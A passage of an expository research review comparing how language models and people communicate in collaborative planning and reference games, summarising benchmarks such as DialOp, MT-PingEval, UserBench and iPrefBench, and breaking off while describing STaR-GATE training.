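In self-play, one copy of GPT-3 played the assistant and other copies played the users, on the same problems people had been given. The prompt for each copy contained the rules, that player's private information, and one complete human conversation as an example, or two for Assignment. If a copy produced an invalid message, such as a proposal from a player who wasn't allowed to make one, it received an error message and tried again.

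Planning needed extra steps because the database of sites didn't fit in the roughly 4,096 tokens that most models could take in at the time. The assistant wrote search queries, and another language model answered them by reading the database. The examples also included written-out thoughts for both parties. In one, the traveller notes that most of the lost points come from travel time and decides to reject the plan.

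These are the averages for people and for self-play:

| Game | Score, people | Score, GPT-3 | Words, people | Words, GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment | 0.92 | 0.59 | 177 | 146 |
| Planning | 0.89 | 0.65 | 143 | 211 |
| Mediation | 0.97 | 0.81 | 119 | 233 |

In Planning, GPT-3 fell short of the best plan by about three times as much as people did and used almost 50% more words. In Mediation, it fell short by about six times as much and used twice as many words. Lin and colleagues did not specify how heavily to penalize extra words, but people did better in these games whatever the penalty.

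According to the summary on Lin and colleagues' project page, language models had longer conversations and lower scores than people in all three games. In Assignment, however, GPT-3 used about 31 fewer words than people. It wasn't more efficient, because it also scored 0.33 lower. Its shorter conversations would be preferable only if the penalty for each word were more than 0.01 points, and with that penalty its 146 words would lose more points than the whole assignment was worth.

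The averages also somewhat overstate GPT-3's performance, because Lin and colleagues left out games in which the players reached no agreement within the limit of 30 or 45 messages. These were 8 of the 114 Planning games and 22 of the 162 Mediation games. Scoring them as 0, since no trip was booked, lowers the average from 0.65 to 0.60 in Planning and from 0.81 to 0.70 in Mediation.

GPT-3 did clearly better than random proposals in Planning and Mediation. In Assignment it did slightly worse than random.

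### GPT-3 with people

A model that plays both sides may do badly because it is a poor assistant or a poor user. For the 2024 version of their paper, Lin and colleagues therefore also had people play with the model. Overall, it scored much lower than human assistants in both tests, despite longer conversations, so a poor simulated user can't be the whole explanation.

People can compensate for several of an assistant's weaknesses, though. If the assistant ignores a request, they can repeat it. If a plan scores badly, they can read the breakdown, see that a distant restaurant lowered the score and ask for a closer one. They can also reject a poor plan instead of accepting it to be agreeable. In self-play, another copy of GPT-3 took the user's role, so it had to remember its preferences, interpret the scores and decide whether to wait for a better plan.

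Self-play may therefore make a model look like a worse assistant than it is. But when a model is paired with a person, the person does some of the assistant's work, so the score doesn't reflect the model's ability alone.

There is also evidence that models like GPT-3 imitate users poorly. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, took 117 of the human conversations from DialOp, along with four other collections, and had language models write the user's next message. They compared models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model that only continues text to follow instructions. Across the collections, people's messages were much less predictable to the tuned models than the models' own messages were. For the untuned models, the two were about equally predictable. Lin and colleagues used an instruction-tuned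 version of GPT-3, so the users in self-play probably resembled assistants more than travellers.

### Finishing a conversation that people had started

In the third test, prompted self-play, the model continues a real conversation between people. Lin and colleagues gave GPT-3 the first half of a conversation, the first three quarters, or everything except the final proposal.

In the first two versions, GPT-3 wrote the rest of the conversation for all parties. When the conversation came within 25 words of the original's length, the program prompted GPT-3 to make its best final proposal, and then accepted whatever it proposed. In the third version, GPT-3 only had to make the proposal, because the people had already exchanged enough information to reach about 90 per cent of the maximum, or nearly 100 per cent in Mediation.

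The three games came out differently:

- In Assignment, GPT-3 did no better than random, however much of the human conversation it had.
- In Planning, it did better the more it had, but even with everything except the final proposal it scored well below the people.
- In Mediation, it did much better than random but no better with most of the conversation than with half of it.

The test was partly meant to show whether a model can work with people's varied ways of talking, since a model that does well with a copy of itself may do poorly with anyone else. In Planning, GPT-3 evidently used some of what people had said. But the third version was the most informative, because it removes the need to ask anything.

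### What was wrong with the conversations

GPT-3's conversations were fluent and sometimes met part of the user's wishes, but they were repetitive. As an assistant in Planning, it asked general questions such as "Do you have any other preferences?" or slightly more specific ones such as "Do you have a price point?" It invented facts about the options and ignored some of what users asked for. Its proposals were often only slightly better than random ones and didn't improve much as the conversation went on, even though the user saw a detailed score for each one.

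Some of the invented facts in Planning may have come from the search step. A language model answered the queries, so the results could include a restaurant that wasn't in the database or the wrong price for a real one, and the assistant had no way to check. Human assistants had a map with filters, which showed only real sites, and a form that calculated the distances.

Lin and colleagues also sorted the messages in the human conversations by purpose, such as sharing information, asking for it, agreeing, explaining, correcting an earlier statement and discussing how to go about the task. Sharing and asking were the most common in every game. In Assignment, players shared information twice as often as they did anything else. In Planning and Mediation, they asked most of their questions early, and answers followed soon after. These counts are approximate because GPT-3 sorted the messages, based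 on two conversations labelled by hand.

Both GPT-3 and people asked questions when acting as the assistant, but they asked different kinds. GPT-3 asked general questions such as "Do you have any other preferences?", while a person might ask whether the traveller would prefer a cheap restaurant far away or a closer one for $10 more. Only the second question is about something the assistant needs to know to choose between two plans, and counting questions would miss this difference.

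### Was it bad at talking or bad at choosing?

Lin and colleagues concluded that models had yet to match people at "communicating efficiently to collaborate on good solutions". They also said that GPT-3 was bad at the final step of finding the best option, and this could explain much of the gap. An assistant that asks excellent questions and understands every answer can still score low if it can't work out which of 9,139 plans fits best.

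Prompted self-play makes it possible to separate the two, at least roughly. Let H be the score of people, S the score of GPT-3 in self-play, and P the score of GPT-3's proposal after a human conversation that is complete except for the proposal. Then

H − S = (H − P) + (P − S)

The first part, H − P, is how far GPT-3 scored below people even when it was given their whole conversation. The second, P − S, is how much better it scored with their conversation than with its own.

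In Assignment, P was no better than random and S was slightly worse. Nearly all of the gap of 0.33 was therefore between P and H, and a better conversation would have made almost no difference. In Planning, GPT-3 did better when it was given more of the human conversation, but P was still well below H, so GPT-3 was worse than people at both conversing and choosing. In Mediation, GPT-3 did not benefit from the second half of the human conversation, in which travellers often explain what they think of particular flights.

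However, H − P measures more than choosing. GPT-3 may have misread the conversation, for instance by treating a site the traveller had rejected as one they wanted. In Planning, it may also have searched badly. To isolate the last step, Lin and colleagues would have had to give GPT-3 the exact preferences and all the relevant facts instead of a conversation, and see how good a plan it found.

Other details suggest that choosing was a large part of the problem. A player in Assignment who said nothing and calculated the best assignment from the cells they could see would do better than random on average. GPT-3 did worse than such a player, even after 146 words of conversation. People scored 0.92, at least 0.12 more than anyone could have scored without their partner's information, so they benefited from talking.

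In Planning, the traveller had a written list of the ten preferences, most of them only a few words long. Real users rarely have such a list. It should make even a vague question useful, because the traveller could answer by copying it out. That might take 50 or 60 words, and the average self-play conversation had 211. The list doesn't include how much each preference matters, but an assistant with a good search method could have found a decent plan by counting them all equally. The conversations were therefore long enough for GPT-3 to get the information it needed to do better.

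### Why one weakness leads to the other

The two parts of the gap are not really independent, because the value of a question depends on what the assistant can do with the answer. In the earlier flight example, asking whether the user cared more about time or price was worth 2.4 points. That assumed an assistant that always books the better flight, given what it believes. Suppose instead that it picks the better one with probability *q* and the worse one otherwise. Without asking, it can expect

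6.8q + 5.6(1 − q)

and after a truthful answer it can expect

9.2q + 3.2(1 − q)

The question is worth the difference, 2.4(2q − 1). If the assistant picks the better flight three times out of four, the question is worth 1.2, half as much as before. If the assistant picks at random, the question is worth nothing, however well it is worded and however honestly the user answers.

An assistant has to find good options before it can tell which questions to ask. For example, it can see that a decision depends on whether a traveller would pay $10 more for a closer restaurant only after it has found the two best plans and compared them. Until then, it can do little better than ask, "Do you have any other preferences?" GPT-3's vague questions may therefore have been partly a result of its poor search, and a better search might have improved the conversation as well as the final choice.

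A few lines of ordinary code can score all 9,139 plans or all 900 pairs of flights almost instantly, and standard algorithms can match reviewers with papers. Lin and colleagues suggested that such tools might help a great deal in Mediation, but no similar program exists for deciding what to ask a user whose preferences are unknown.

### Giving the model a solver

Jeknić, Duchnowski and Koller (2025), in *Collaborative Problem-Solving in an Optimization Game*, tried this in a similar game with a later model, GPT-4o. Two players have to walk through a house together, visiting each of six rooms once and returning to the start. A hallway with coins in it connects every pair of rooms. Each player sees only their own coins, and they want the route with the highest combined total. The best next room for one player is often not the best for both, so they have to exchange information.

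The researchers built four versions of the agent, each of which played 100 games against itself:

| Agent | Valid route | Best route |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a prompt | 71% | 28% |
| With a record of the partner's coins | 65% | 25% |
| With that and a record of the rooms agreed so far | 86% | 17% |
| With both records and an exact solver | 98% | 45% |

The solver calculated the best complete route from the coins known so far, and the model used it to decide what to say. The last two rows show its effect most clearly, because those agents were otherwise the same. Adding the solver raised the share of games with the best route from 17 to 45 per cent. So poor calculation accounted for much of what looked like poor collaboration, at least in this game.

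But the agents still missed the best route in more than half of the games, and the solver can't have been the reason if it had all the numbers. Six rooms have 15 hallways between them, so each player could have listed all their coins in one message. Instead, the agents nearly always agreed on one room at a time, as in the example in their prompt. The solver counted unreported coins as zero and had to keep the rooms the players had already agreed on. Because the agents didn't ask for or share information early enough, they committed to parts of a route before they knew enough to choose it, and neither they nor the solver could undo those choices.

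Jeknić and colleagues then had people play 50 games with the first version and 50 with the last. Players found the best route in five games (10 per cent) without the solver and ten (20 per cent) with it, a difference that could well be due to chance. They finished fewer games with the solver (76 per cent) than without it (88 per cent), mostly because participants didn't press the button to submit their route or hardly wrote anything. The researchers attribute this to running one experiment on a weekday and the other at a weekend. They didn't have pairs of people play the game, so it isn't known how close either agent came to a human partner.

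### How good a standard are the pairs of people?

The people in Lin and colleagues' games didn't have a solver either, and they still came close to the best decisions, so GPT-3's inability to search well was a real disadvantage compared with a human assistant. But a fair test of communication would give both kinds of assistant the same help with calculation, and the people had more help. A player who could see a map and filter it with checkboxes didn't have to work out which query to write or calculate distances.

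The travellers also differed from real ones because they were playing a part, with preferences from a list, and saw exactly how many points each proposal was worth and why. Both human and simulated users had this information, so it doesn't explain the difference between them. But it made proposals more useful than they would be in real life. A real traveller who is shown three restaurants may feel that something is wrong with the plan, but wouldn't know that the walk between the second and the third accounts for 40 per cent of the loss. People made an average of three proposals per game in Planning, and with real travellers they might have needed more, or asked more questions first.

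Finally, the bonus depended only on the score, so long messages didn't reduce it, although people who are paid by the job have a reason to finish soon. The 143 words that people used in Planning therefore don't measure how much conversation the task requires. If each word had reduced the bonus, a pair might have settled for a slightly worse plan after half as many. The experiment shows that people reached better decisions than GPT-3, and used fewer words in two of the games, but it doesn't show that they found the best balance between decision quality and number of words.

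### Has anyone repeated it?

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the three games with a current model. *The DialOp Environments* (Lin, Tomlin and colleagues, 2023) released the games and the human conversations, but in June 2026 the page still listed the code for self-play and prompted self-play as "Coming soon". Anyone who wanted to repeat those tests would have had to write that code themselves.

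The closest evidence comes from a benchmark in *Who's the MVP?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which measured how much different parts of an AI agent contribute to its success. The benchmark includes 250 travel-planning tasks and 150 flight-booking tasks inspired by Planning and Mediation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, scored 71.9 per cent on travel planning and 62.9 per cent on flight booking. The much smaller Llama 3 8B scored 58.7 and 19.9 per cent.

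These figures can't be compared with those from 2023. In the new travel task, the user states three requirements at the start and may add others later. In the flight task, both travellers give the assistant their calendars and requirements, so it no longer has to ask about private appointments. Yang and colleagues also scored the results differently and did not have people play the assistant.

Later studies have compared newer models with people on other tasks. In one of them, *MT-PingEval* (2026), two players with different private information have to work together. The only comparison with people on DialOp itself used GPT-3, so it does not show how a current model would perform.

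## Why do fluent models still communicate inefficiently?

Language models have become much better at search and calculation since GPT-3, but most still do worse when a partner has part of the information. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models, including GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on six-by-six mazes. Each model worked first alone with the whole map, then alone with two partial maps that each hid about half the squares, and finally with a copy of itself. Each copy saw one of the partial maps, and the two had to agree on every move.

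Half the models solved nearly every maze when working alone with the whole map. About a third did clearly worse alone with two partial maps, so they had trouble combining the information even without a partner. But nearly all the models did clearly worse with a partner than alone. If a model can solve a maze when it sees both halves of the map, but not when a copy of itself has to describe one half, its reasoning about mazes can't be the whole problem.

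Fluent models may still communicate inefficiently because they say too little per word, agree too readily, stop too early, ask questions without a purpose, fail to repair misunderstandings, or fail to use the answers they get.

### The same number of tokens in more turns

*MT-PingEval*, from Google DeepMind, tests whether models benefit from back-and-forth conversation. In its five games, two players have different private information, such as photographs, that is hard to put into a short text. The players take 2, 4, 8 or 16 turns in total, and each player's limit of 128 tokens is divided equally among their own turns. With 2 turns, one player sends one message of up to 128 tokens and the other answers. With 16 turns, each player can send eight messages of up to 16 tokens (about 12 words).

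Allowing more turns should never lower a pair's score. A player who can describe a photograph in one 128-token message can also split that message into eight pieces, while the partner writes "go on" until the last piece and then answers. So a pair can match any 2-turn score with 16 turns, and a well-chosen question might raise it.

More turns don't always help, though. The researchers call a game level-*k* interactive if *k* turns, with messages of limited length, are enough to reach a given expected score. If one message is enough, further turns are unnecessary. A score that stays flat as turns are added may therefore mean that the game didn't need a conversation, but a falling score means that the players used the extra turns badly.

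The researchers ran 1,000 cases of each game with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Qwen-VL 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They tested the Gemini models with and without reasoning before each message. The reasoning didn't count towards the 128 tokens.

| Game | What the players have to do | Effect of more turns |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Decide which of their two boards came earlier in the same game | Gemini without reasoning improved somewhat, and the three other models stayed near chance |
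| COVR | Answer a question about two photographs, one seen by each player | Mostly flat |
| MD3 | Find the photograph that one player describes among the other's six | Every model got worse |
| Tangram | Do the same with four abstract shapes | Every model got worse |
| Name-game | Find the one person who is on both players' lists | Scores rose |

In COVR, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with reasoning fell from 61.5 per cent at 2 turns to 58.8 per cent at 16. Without reasoning, its accuracy rose from 53.2 to 59.3 per cent. The researchers suggest that private reasoning and conversation may sometimes serve the same purpose.

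Models did better in longer name games mostly because they could make more guesses. They usually proposed one person per turn, even when they had enough tokens to list several. A player who does this with a list of nine people can propose one of them in the 2-turn game and eight in the 16-turn game, so the chance of a lucky match rises without any strategy. At 16 turns, a program that proposed people at random, without repeats, beat every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning.

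Newer Gemini Flash models, up to version 3.5, showed similar trends. Even when Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.5 Flash had a fixed number of tokens per turn, so that more turns meant more tokens in total, extra turns didn't consistently help with the photographs or shapes, although Gemini 3.5 Flash did improve at chess.

### Too little information, or too much agreement?

If models filled their messages with padding, a token limit would hurt them most when each message was short. To test this, the researchers measured lexical density:

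100 × share of content words × novelty

Novelty is high when a message uses words that are rare in the rest of the conversation. In the photograph game, the models scored 40 to 70 on novelty, while people playing a similar game scored about 25. Density also had no consistent relation to success. Gemma's chess messages were the densest, with phrases such as "strong central pawn structure", but its answers were no better than chance. A piece count would have given its partner much more information, since the number of pieces can only fall during a game, but only Gemini 2.5 Pro used that strategy.

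The comparison exaggerates the difference between the models and people, because the people were speaking and often said "okay" or "um". The measure also favours short conversations, which leave less room for repetition. Still, the measure doesn't support the idea that the models failed because they said too little per word; more often, they said the wrong things.

Excessive agreement doesn't explain much of the inefficiency either, at least in chess. Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning suggested an answer before committing to it in 43 per cent of eight-turn games, and Pro with reasoning did so in 21 per cent. Their partners were far more likely to accept a correct suggestion than a wrong one. Accepted suggestions were right 90 per cent of the time for Flash and 95 per cent for Pro, compared with 83 and 91 per cent for their final answers overall.

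The partners accepted wrong suggestions about half the time or more, but this did little harm to the overall scores. They also often agreed in tone, and one player apologised for a claim and then repeated it. A language model that judged the transcripts found uncritical agreement or acceptance of a false premise in 16 to 20 per cent of chess games, with no clear link to success. These tests paired models with copies of themselves, and Davidson and colleagues found that such pairs disagree less often than pairs of different models. The tests also don't show how a model would react to a user who is confidently wrong.

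### Stopping too early

In the two picture games, models often ended the conversation long before they had to. Gemini 2.5 Pro used on average fewer than four of the 16 turns allowed in the photograph game, so the player describing the photograph sent about two messages, or at most 32 of the 128 tokens available. The models guessed even though they were told it was better to ask for clarification.

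This is the best explanation for the falling scores in those games. With only 2 turns, the first player has to put the whole description into one message, but with 16, the first player sends only part of it and the partner may answer before getting the rest. An assistant makes the same mistake when it recommends a hotel after hearing only the user's budget.

Early stopping can't be the general explanation, however, because in other tasks models talk for longer than people and still do worse.

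### Talking without a purpose

A conversation can be long and informative without getting closer to a decision. *MT-PingEval* looks for signs of this by measuring whether neighbouring sentences stay on the same subject. The coherence score is

3C + 2R + S

where C is the share of transitions that continue with the same subject, R the share that keep it but make it less prominent, and S the share that change it smoothly. Abrupt changes count for nothing. In the photograph game, people scored 0.86, higher than every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro without reasoning.

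But reasoning lowered the Gemini models' coherence even in games where it improved their results. Exchanges such as "Do you know a Pisces?" and "I don't know a Pisces" also count as coherent, though the players may only be guessing. So we can't use the score to determine whether a lack of purpose caused the failures.

The people in this comparison succeeded 86 to 91 per cent of the time, more often than the models, and used about 60 words per photograph, but they played under different conditions. They spoke instead of typing and had no limit on words or turns, but had a reason to be brief because they had five minutes to solve as many cases as they could. Having 12 distractors instead of six made their task harder, but it was also easier because "no match" was never the answer.

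The lengths are also in different units. The 60 words are the total for both people, while each model used fewer than 50 tokens, except GPT-4o with 2 turns. At 1.3 tokens per word, the two people together used about 78 tokens, and two models together used fewer than 100. The researchers conclude that people were more efficient, but these figures show only that people succeeded more often, not that they used fewer words.

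Sikarwar, Mishra and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *Communicating about Space*, where people and models did the same task by text. Two players see the same furnished room from different positions. One gets a question, such as which object is closest to the purple door, and they have up to ten rounds to work out the answer. Pairs of students got 95 per cent of 250 questions right and used about 200 words per conversation. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro with reasoning, got 72 per cent right. The models, which also included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and several open ones, averaged 438 words per conversation.

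Part of this gap comes from poor spatial reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning got 78 per cent when it saw both views and 68 per cent when it had to talk to a copy of itself. The students got 95 per cent, so having to communicate accounts for about 10 of the 27 points between them and the communicating models. This split is rough because the students answered only a subset of the questions.

The students mentioned several objects at first, but quickly settled on one or two that both could see and then exchanged only what they needed for the question. GPT-5.2 narrowed its focus more gradually, while the Gemini 3 models kept mentioning many objects in every turn. This is better evidence than the coherence score that the models lacked a purpose, because they kept describing the room when they should have been using what they already knew about it.

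### Repairing misunderstandings

Sikarwar and colleagues also found that the students who had started to reason wrongly recovered in 79 per cent of conversations, compared with 28 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro and 8 per cent for Qwen3-VL 32B.

Gemini 3 Flash had the correct answers when it classified which conversations had gone wrong and which had recovered. A conversation that ends with the right answer is easier to classify as a recovery, so the repair rate partly measures accuracy. The human rate is also probably based on no more than about 60 conversations, since the students got only about 12 questions wrong. But the difference in repair rates is large enough that these problems are unlikely to explain all of it.

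The researchers read 150 of Gemini 3 Pro's failed conversations to find out what went wrong. Failures to match objects between the two views, such as treating two different objects as the same one, made up 46 per cent of the errors. Misperceptions made up only 20 per cent, and the rest were mistakes about directions and layout.

Davidson and colleagues give an example of such a mistake going unnoticed. Two copies of Grok 3 gave positions in the maze as pairs of numbers, but one put the row first and the other the column. The start was at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5), which mean the same in both systems, so the copies seemed to agree until they disagreed about what was at (1,2).

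A good opening message can prevent this. When o3 started a conversation, it defined its coordinates, gave its starting position and asked for the missing squares. Davidson and colleagues scored each attempt by the share of the distance to the goal that the players covered. When o3 worked with the weaker GPT-4.1 mini, the pair scored 0.77 if o3 spoke first and 0.62 if GPT-4.1 mini did. A single opening message from o3 considerably improved the results of two weaker models. Bringing o3 in later helped less, perhaps because o3 then copied its partner's way of talking.

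Travel assistants usually reply to a user who hasn't defined any terms. If the user asks for somewhere "central", the assistant could settle early whether that means near the station or near the old town. The maze results suggest that this is easier at the start than after several rounds of proposals, though those experiments had no human participants.

### Agreeing on what to call things

People also save effort by reusing names that have worked before. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this with pictures of baskets that have no obvious names. One player described 12 baskets in order, and the other had to find them among 16. They played four rounds with the same baskets in a different order. The model was GPT-5.2, without reasoning.

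| Describer | Partner | Pairs | Change in accuracy per round | Change in words per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 32 | +4.0 points | −75 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 18 | −5.3 points | +11 |
| GPT-5.2 | Person | 17 | −15.3 points | −25 |
| Person | GPT-5.2 | 22 | −1.1 points | −129 |

The changes in words could be due to chance for every kind of pair except two people. So could the change in accuracy in the last row.

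Pairs of people started at 80 per cent accuracy and ended above 90. One pair discussed a basket at length, then settled on the name "scary rodent" and kept using it. Pairs of GPT-5.2 started at 92 per cent but fell to 77. They used about three times as many words as people in the first round and never became briefer. One model often repeated the other's whole description to confirm it, where a person would write "got it".

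When a person was paired with GPT-5.2, the results depended on who described the baskets. When the person did, the conversations were longer than in any other condition. When GPT-5.2 did, it kept adding new words to descriptions that had already worked, and some people asked it to clarify, then gave up.

Poor communication caused only part of the fall in accuracy. In later rounds, GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order, which even a perfect partner couldn't have corrected. In small follow-up tests with reasoning turned on, pairs of GPT-5.2 got 92 to 100 per cent right in the last round, but their conversations remained wordy. Reasoning may therefore help a model keep track of the task without making it more concise. However, each of these tests had at most two runs, as did tests that paired GPT-5.2 with Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5, where last-round accuracy ranged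 from 8 to 63 per cent.

### Finding out what the user wants

The players in these games know what they are looking for, but a decision-support assistant first has to find out what would make an option good. *UserBench* (Qian, Liu et al., 2025) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, on travel planning. The simulated user starts with a vague request and hints at a preference only when the assistant asks about it or has made no progress for several turns. For example, a user who wants a direct flight might say they have a packed schedule and like to keep transit time short.

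For each part of the trip, the assistant picks one option. The best option scores 1, other suitable options score 0.8, and the rest score 0. GPT-4o had the highest average, 0.33. Picking at random from the usual mix of options would score at most about 0.18, and three of the smaller models did no better than that. Claude 4 Sonnet learned more of the preferences by asking than any other model, but still only 26 per cent.

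Many models guessed before they had enough information. Giving them more turns didn't reliably help, because the conversations became repetitive or went off topic. When Qian and colleagues let the assistants name several options and counted only the best, GPT-4o's score rose to 0.71 because its answers covered more possibilities. It had still uncovered only 15 per cent of the users' preferences.

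Newer models have the same difficulty. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Kimi K3 and two versions of Qwen 3.8 in October 2026. The assistant carries out 130 vague requests on a simulated phone and has a record of 3,051 things the user has done. It can work out some missing details from this record, such as the user's usual restaurant, but it has to ask for others, such as how many people are coming tomorrow.

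Claude Opus 5 did best. It completed 92 per cent of the required actions, such as making a reservation, but got every detail right in only 48 per cent of tasks. It asked for 44 per cent of the details that only the user knew, and no other model asked for more than 26 per cent.

Ning and colleagues then told two of the models to look for gaps and ask about them before starting:

| | Sonnet 5 | Sonnet 5, told to clarify | Qwen 3.8 27B | Qwen 3.8 27B, told to clarify |
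|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with every detail right | 39% | 54% | 26% | 35% |
| Needed details asked for | 26% | 85% | 21% | 69% |
| Share of questions that were needed | 60% | 43% | 71% | 61% |
| Messages to the user per task | 0.24 | 1.37 | 0.21 | 0.84 |

The instruction made both models more successful, but they also asked more unnecessary questions. Each task had an average of 0.89 details that only the user knew. The figures therefore imply that Sonnet 5 asked about 0.5 additional necessary questions per task and almost one additional unnecessary question. Success still rose by about 13 percentage points for each extra message, so many users would probably accept the extra questions for an important booking, but not for every small errand.

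The failed attempts suggest why the models asked so little by default. Sometimes a model noticed that a detail was missing but guessed it. In its reasoning, Qwen often considered whether to ask, then argued for guessing. In other cases the model didn't notice that there was a decision to make. One user asked for a round trip without giving dates, and the assistant kept the dates the app had filled in.

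The models asked more than twice as often when the user's preferred option was unavailable. They seem to detect an obstacle more easily than missing information. A longer record of the user's past also made them ask fewer questions, including necessary ones. Qwen asked for 34 per cent of the needed details with no record and 21 per cent with the full record. Training that rewards immediate answers may contribute to this behaviour.

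Some newer models may be better at choosing questions. In the earlier tests of demands on users' attention, GPT-6 Astra gained far more from a few questions than GPT-4.1 did from many. But those tests didn't measure the same thing as iPrefBench, so they don't show how GPT-6 Astra would do on it.

### Using the answers

Learning more about a user doesn't always lead to a better choice. In UserBench, Claude 4 Sonnet learned the most preferences but scored slightly below GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

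Su and Healey (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Enough*, tried to separate asking from answering. They trained two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on conversations about company finances. Before training, the models almost never asked for clarification when a question was ambiguous. Afterwards they asked 68 and 71 per cent of the time, respectively. But when they asked, only 28 and 18 per cent of their final answers were right. Su and Healey conclude that answering after clarification is now the main problem.

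Their figures don't quite establish this, because asking any question at all counted as the right action. The simulated user answered irrelevant questions with "irrelevant", which gave the model nothing to use. So some of the wrong answers must have come from bad questions, and others may have come from misreading financial tables.

iPrefBench gives a more favourable picture of newer models. Once told to clarify, Sonnet 5 asked for 85 per cent of the details that only the user knew and got about 82 per cent of them right. For Qwen, the figures were 69 and 65 per cent. Both evidently used most of the answers they received. These were mostly simple facts such as a date or the size of a party, whereas UserBench requires the assistant to interpret hints and weigh them against many options. How well a model uses an answer therefore seems to depend on how much reasoning the answer requires.

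It also depends on what the other party says. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, explain why naming a preferred option can leave out too much. In a version of their example, Alice and Bob have to answer a question with yes or no. Alice knows b₁ and b₃, and Bob knows b₂. Each of these is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the probability that the answer is yes is

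0.5 + 0.20b₁ + 0.15b₁b₂ + 0.10b₁b₂b₃

Suppose b₁ and b₃ are +1 and b₂ is −1. The probability of yes is then 0.45, so the better answer is no. If Alice and Bob exchange only their best guesses, both say yes, because Alice puts the probability at 0.70 and Bob puts it at 0.55. Bob would have said yes whatever b₂ was, so Alice learns nothing from his answer and they settle on yes. If they exchange probabilities instead, Alice can tell from Bob's 0.55 that b₂ is −1, and she corrects her estimate to 0.45. With best guesses alone, they choose the worse answer a quarter of the time.

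Shi and colleagues then tried this on the maze task with four OpenAI models: GPT-5, the mini and nano versions of GPT-5.4, and the older GPT-4.1-mini. Having the models state a probability for each move helped little or not at all, because their probabilities were unreliable. When a small program corrected the probabilities, the success rate after four rounds at least doubled. Passing on the full response worked much worse, with almost no successful attempts by GPT-4.1-mini or GPT-5.4-nano, the only models in that comparison. Yet GPT-5.4-nano could solve more than 85 per cent of the mazes alone when it had the whole map.

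Part of the improvement had nothing to do with communication. The correct move was down or right 97 per cent of the time, and the program could learn this from its 100 training mazes. For GPT-5.4-nano, a simple rule against moving up or left worked about as well. But the full responses failed, which shows that saying more doesn't help if the partner can't use it. Similarly, a user who only says "I prefer flight A" doesn't reveal whether a small discount on flight B would change their mind.

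### Several users at once

Groups make efficient communication harder because an assistant has to learn several people's preferences and notice where they conflict. *GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) contains 650 group trips, with an average of 4.2 simulated users per trip. Each user has things they must have, prefer, want to avoid or reject, and reveals them only when the assistant asks or when a plan violates a strong preference. More than three quarters of the groups have at least one conflict. The assistant can ask someone to compromise or can split the group for part of the trip, which lowers its score.

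The benchmark keeps three records for each user: their original preferences, what the assistant believes they are, and what they are after any compromise. It can therefore score how much the assistant learned separately from how good the plan is. It also measures fairness by dividing the utility of the least satisfied user by that of the most satisfied. A plan that gives two travellers 8 and 2 points has a fairness of 25 per cent, while one that gives them 5 each has a fairness of 100 per cent, although the average is the same.

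Cheng and colleagues tested a wide range of leading models, and each produced a valid plan in fewer than 12 per cent of cases. A plan is valid if it passes nine checks on matters such as transport, lodging, timing and costs, so this result is weak evidence of how well the models communicate. An assistant could learn every traveller's preferences and still fail because it left out a hotel, while a plan that nobody in the group would enjoy could pass.

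## Can models be trained to ask fewer and better questions?

In iPrefBench, a simple instruction to look for gaps made models ask for far more of the details they needed, but also for more details they didn't need. Training might teach a model to recognize which details it needs. However, the usual way of training assistants may be one reason they ask so few questions.

### Why models answer instead of asking

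Developers often have people compare two replies to the same conversation, then train the model to write replies like the preferred ones. Suppose that in the earlier flight example, one reply books flight A, which has an expected score of 6.8, and the other asks whether time or price matters more. At this point the question has only made work for the user. Its benefit of 2.4 points comes with the next reply, which the raters never see. Six in ten raters also care most about time, so flight A is already exactly what they want, and a majority vote would favor booking it.

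Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) offer this explanation as speculation in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*. *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (2024) adds that raters who judge single replies rarely see a conversation in which a question proved useful, and may find even a wrong or long-winded answer more helpful than a question.

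Some evidence suggests that training on preferences reduces asking. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) compared when models and people do things that establish mutual understanding, such as asking clarifying or follow-up questions. Training versions of the model Mistral to imitate good replies had no detectable effect. But the longer these versions were then trained on pairs of better and worse replies, the less their behaviour matched people's, with an average correlation of −0.79. With another preference-training method, the models did these things 7 per cent less often on average.

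These results don't show that the raters' focus on the short term was the cause. Raters may also dislike questions because many of them are unnecessary, and the models are from 2023. Ratings of single replies can also take future benefits into account. A rating prompt in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) instructs an AI rater to give credit for drawing out information that will help later, and warns against irrelevant questions. But the rater still has to guess how much the user's answer will help.

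Zhang and colleagues tested how well single-reply ratings pick out good questions. They trained three small models, which always asked a question before answering, to prefer the questions that a rating program scored highest. The program had learned from 3.8 million comparisons of single replies. Scores for how well the final answers matched what users expected, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose by 2.4 points for Llama 2 and 0.7 for Gemma, and fell by 0.6 for Llama 3. Training the models instead to prefer questions that led to the right answers raised the scores by 5.0 to 6.9 points. So the single-reply ratings helped somewhat in identifying useful questions, but not much.

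### Imitating good questions

The simplest alternative is to simulate many conversations, keep the ones that turned out well, and train the model to imitate them. Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, did this with everyday requests, such as how to prepare for a job interview:

1. GPT-4 reads a request and a description of an invented person, and writes an ideal reply for that person.
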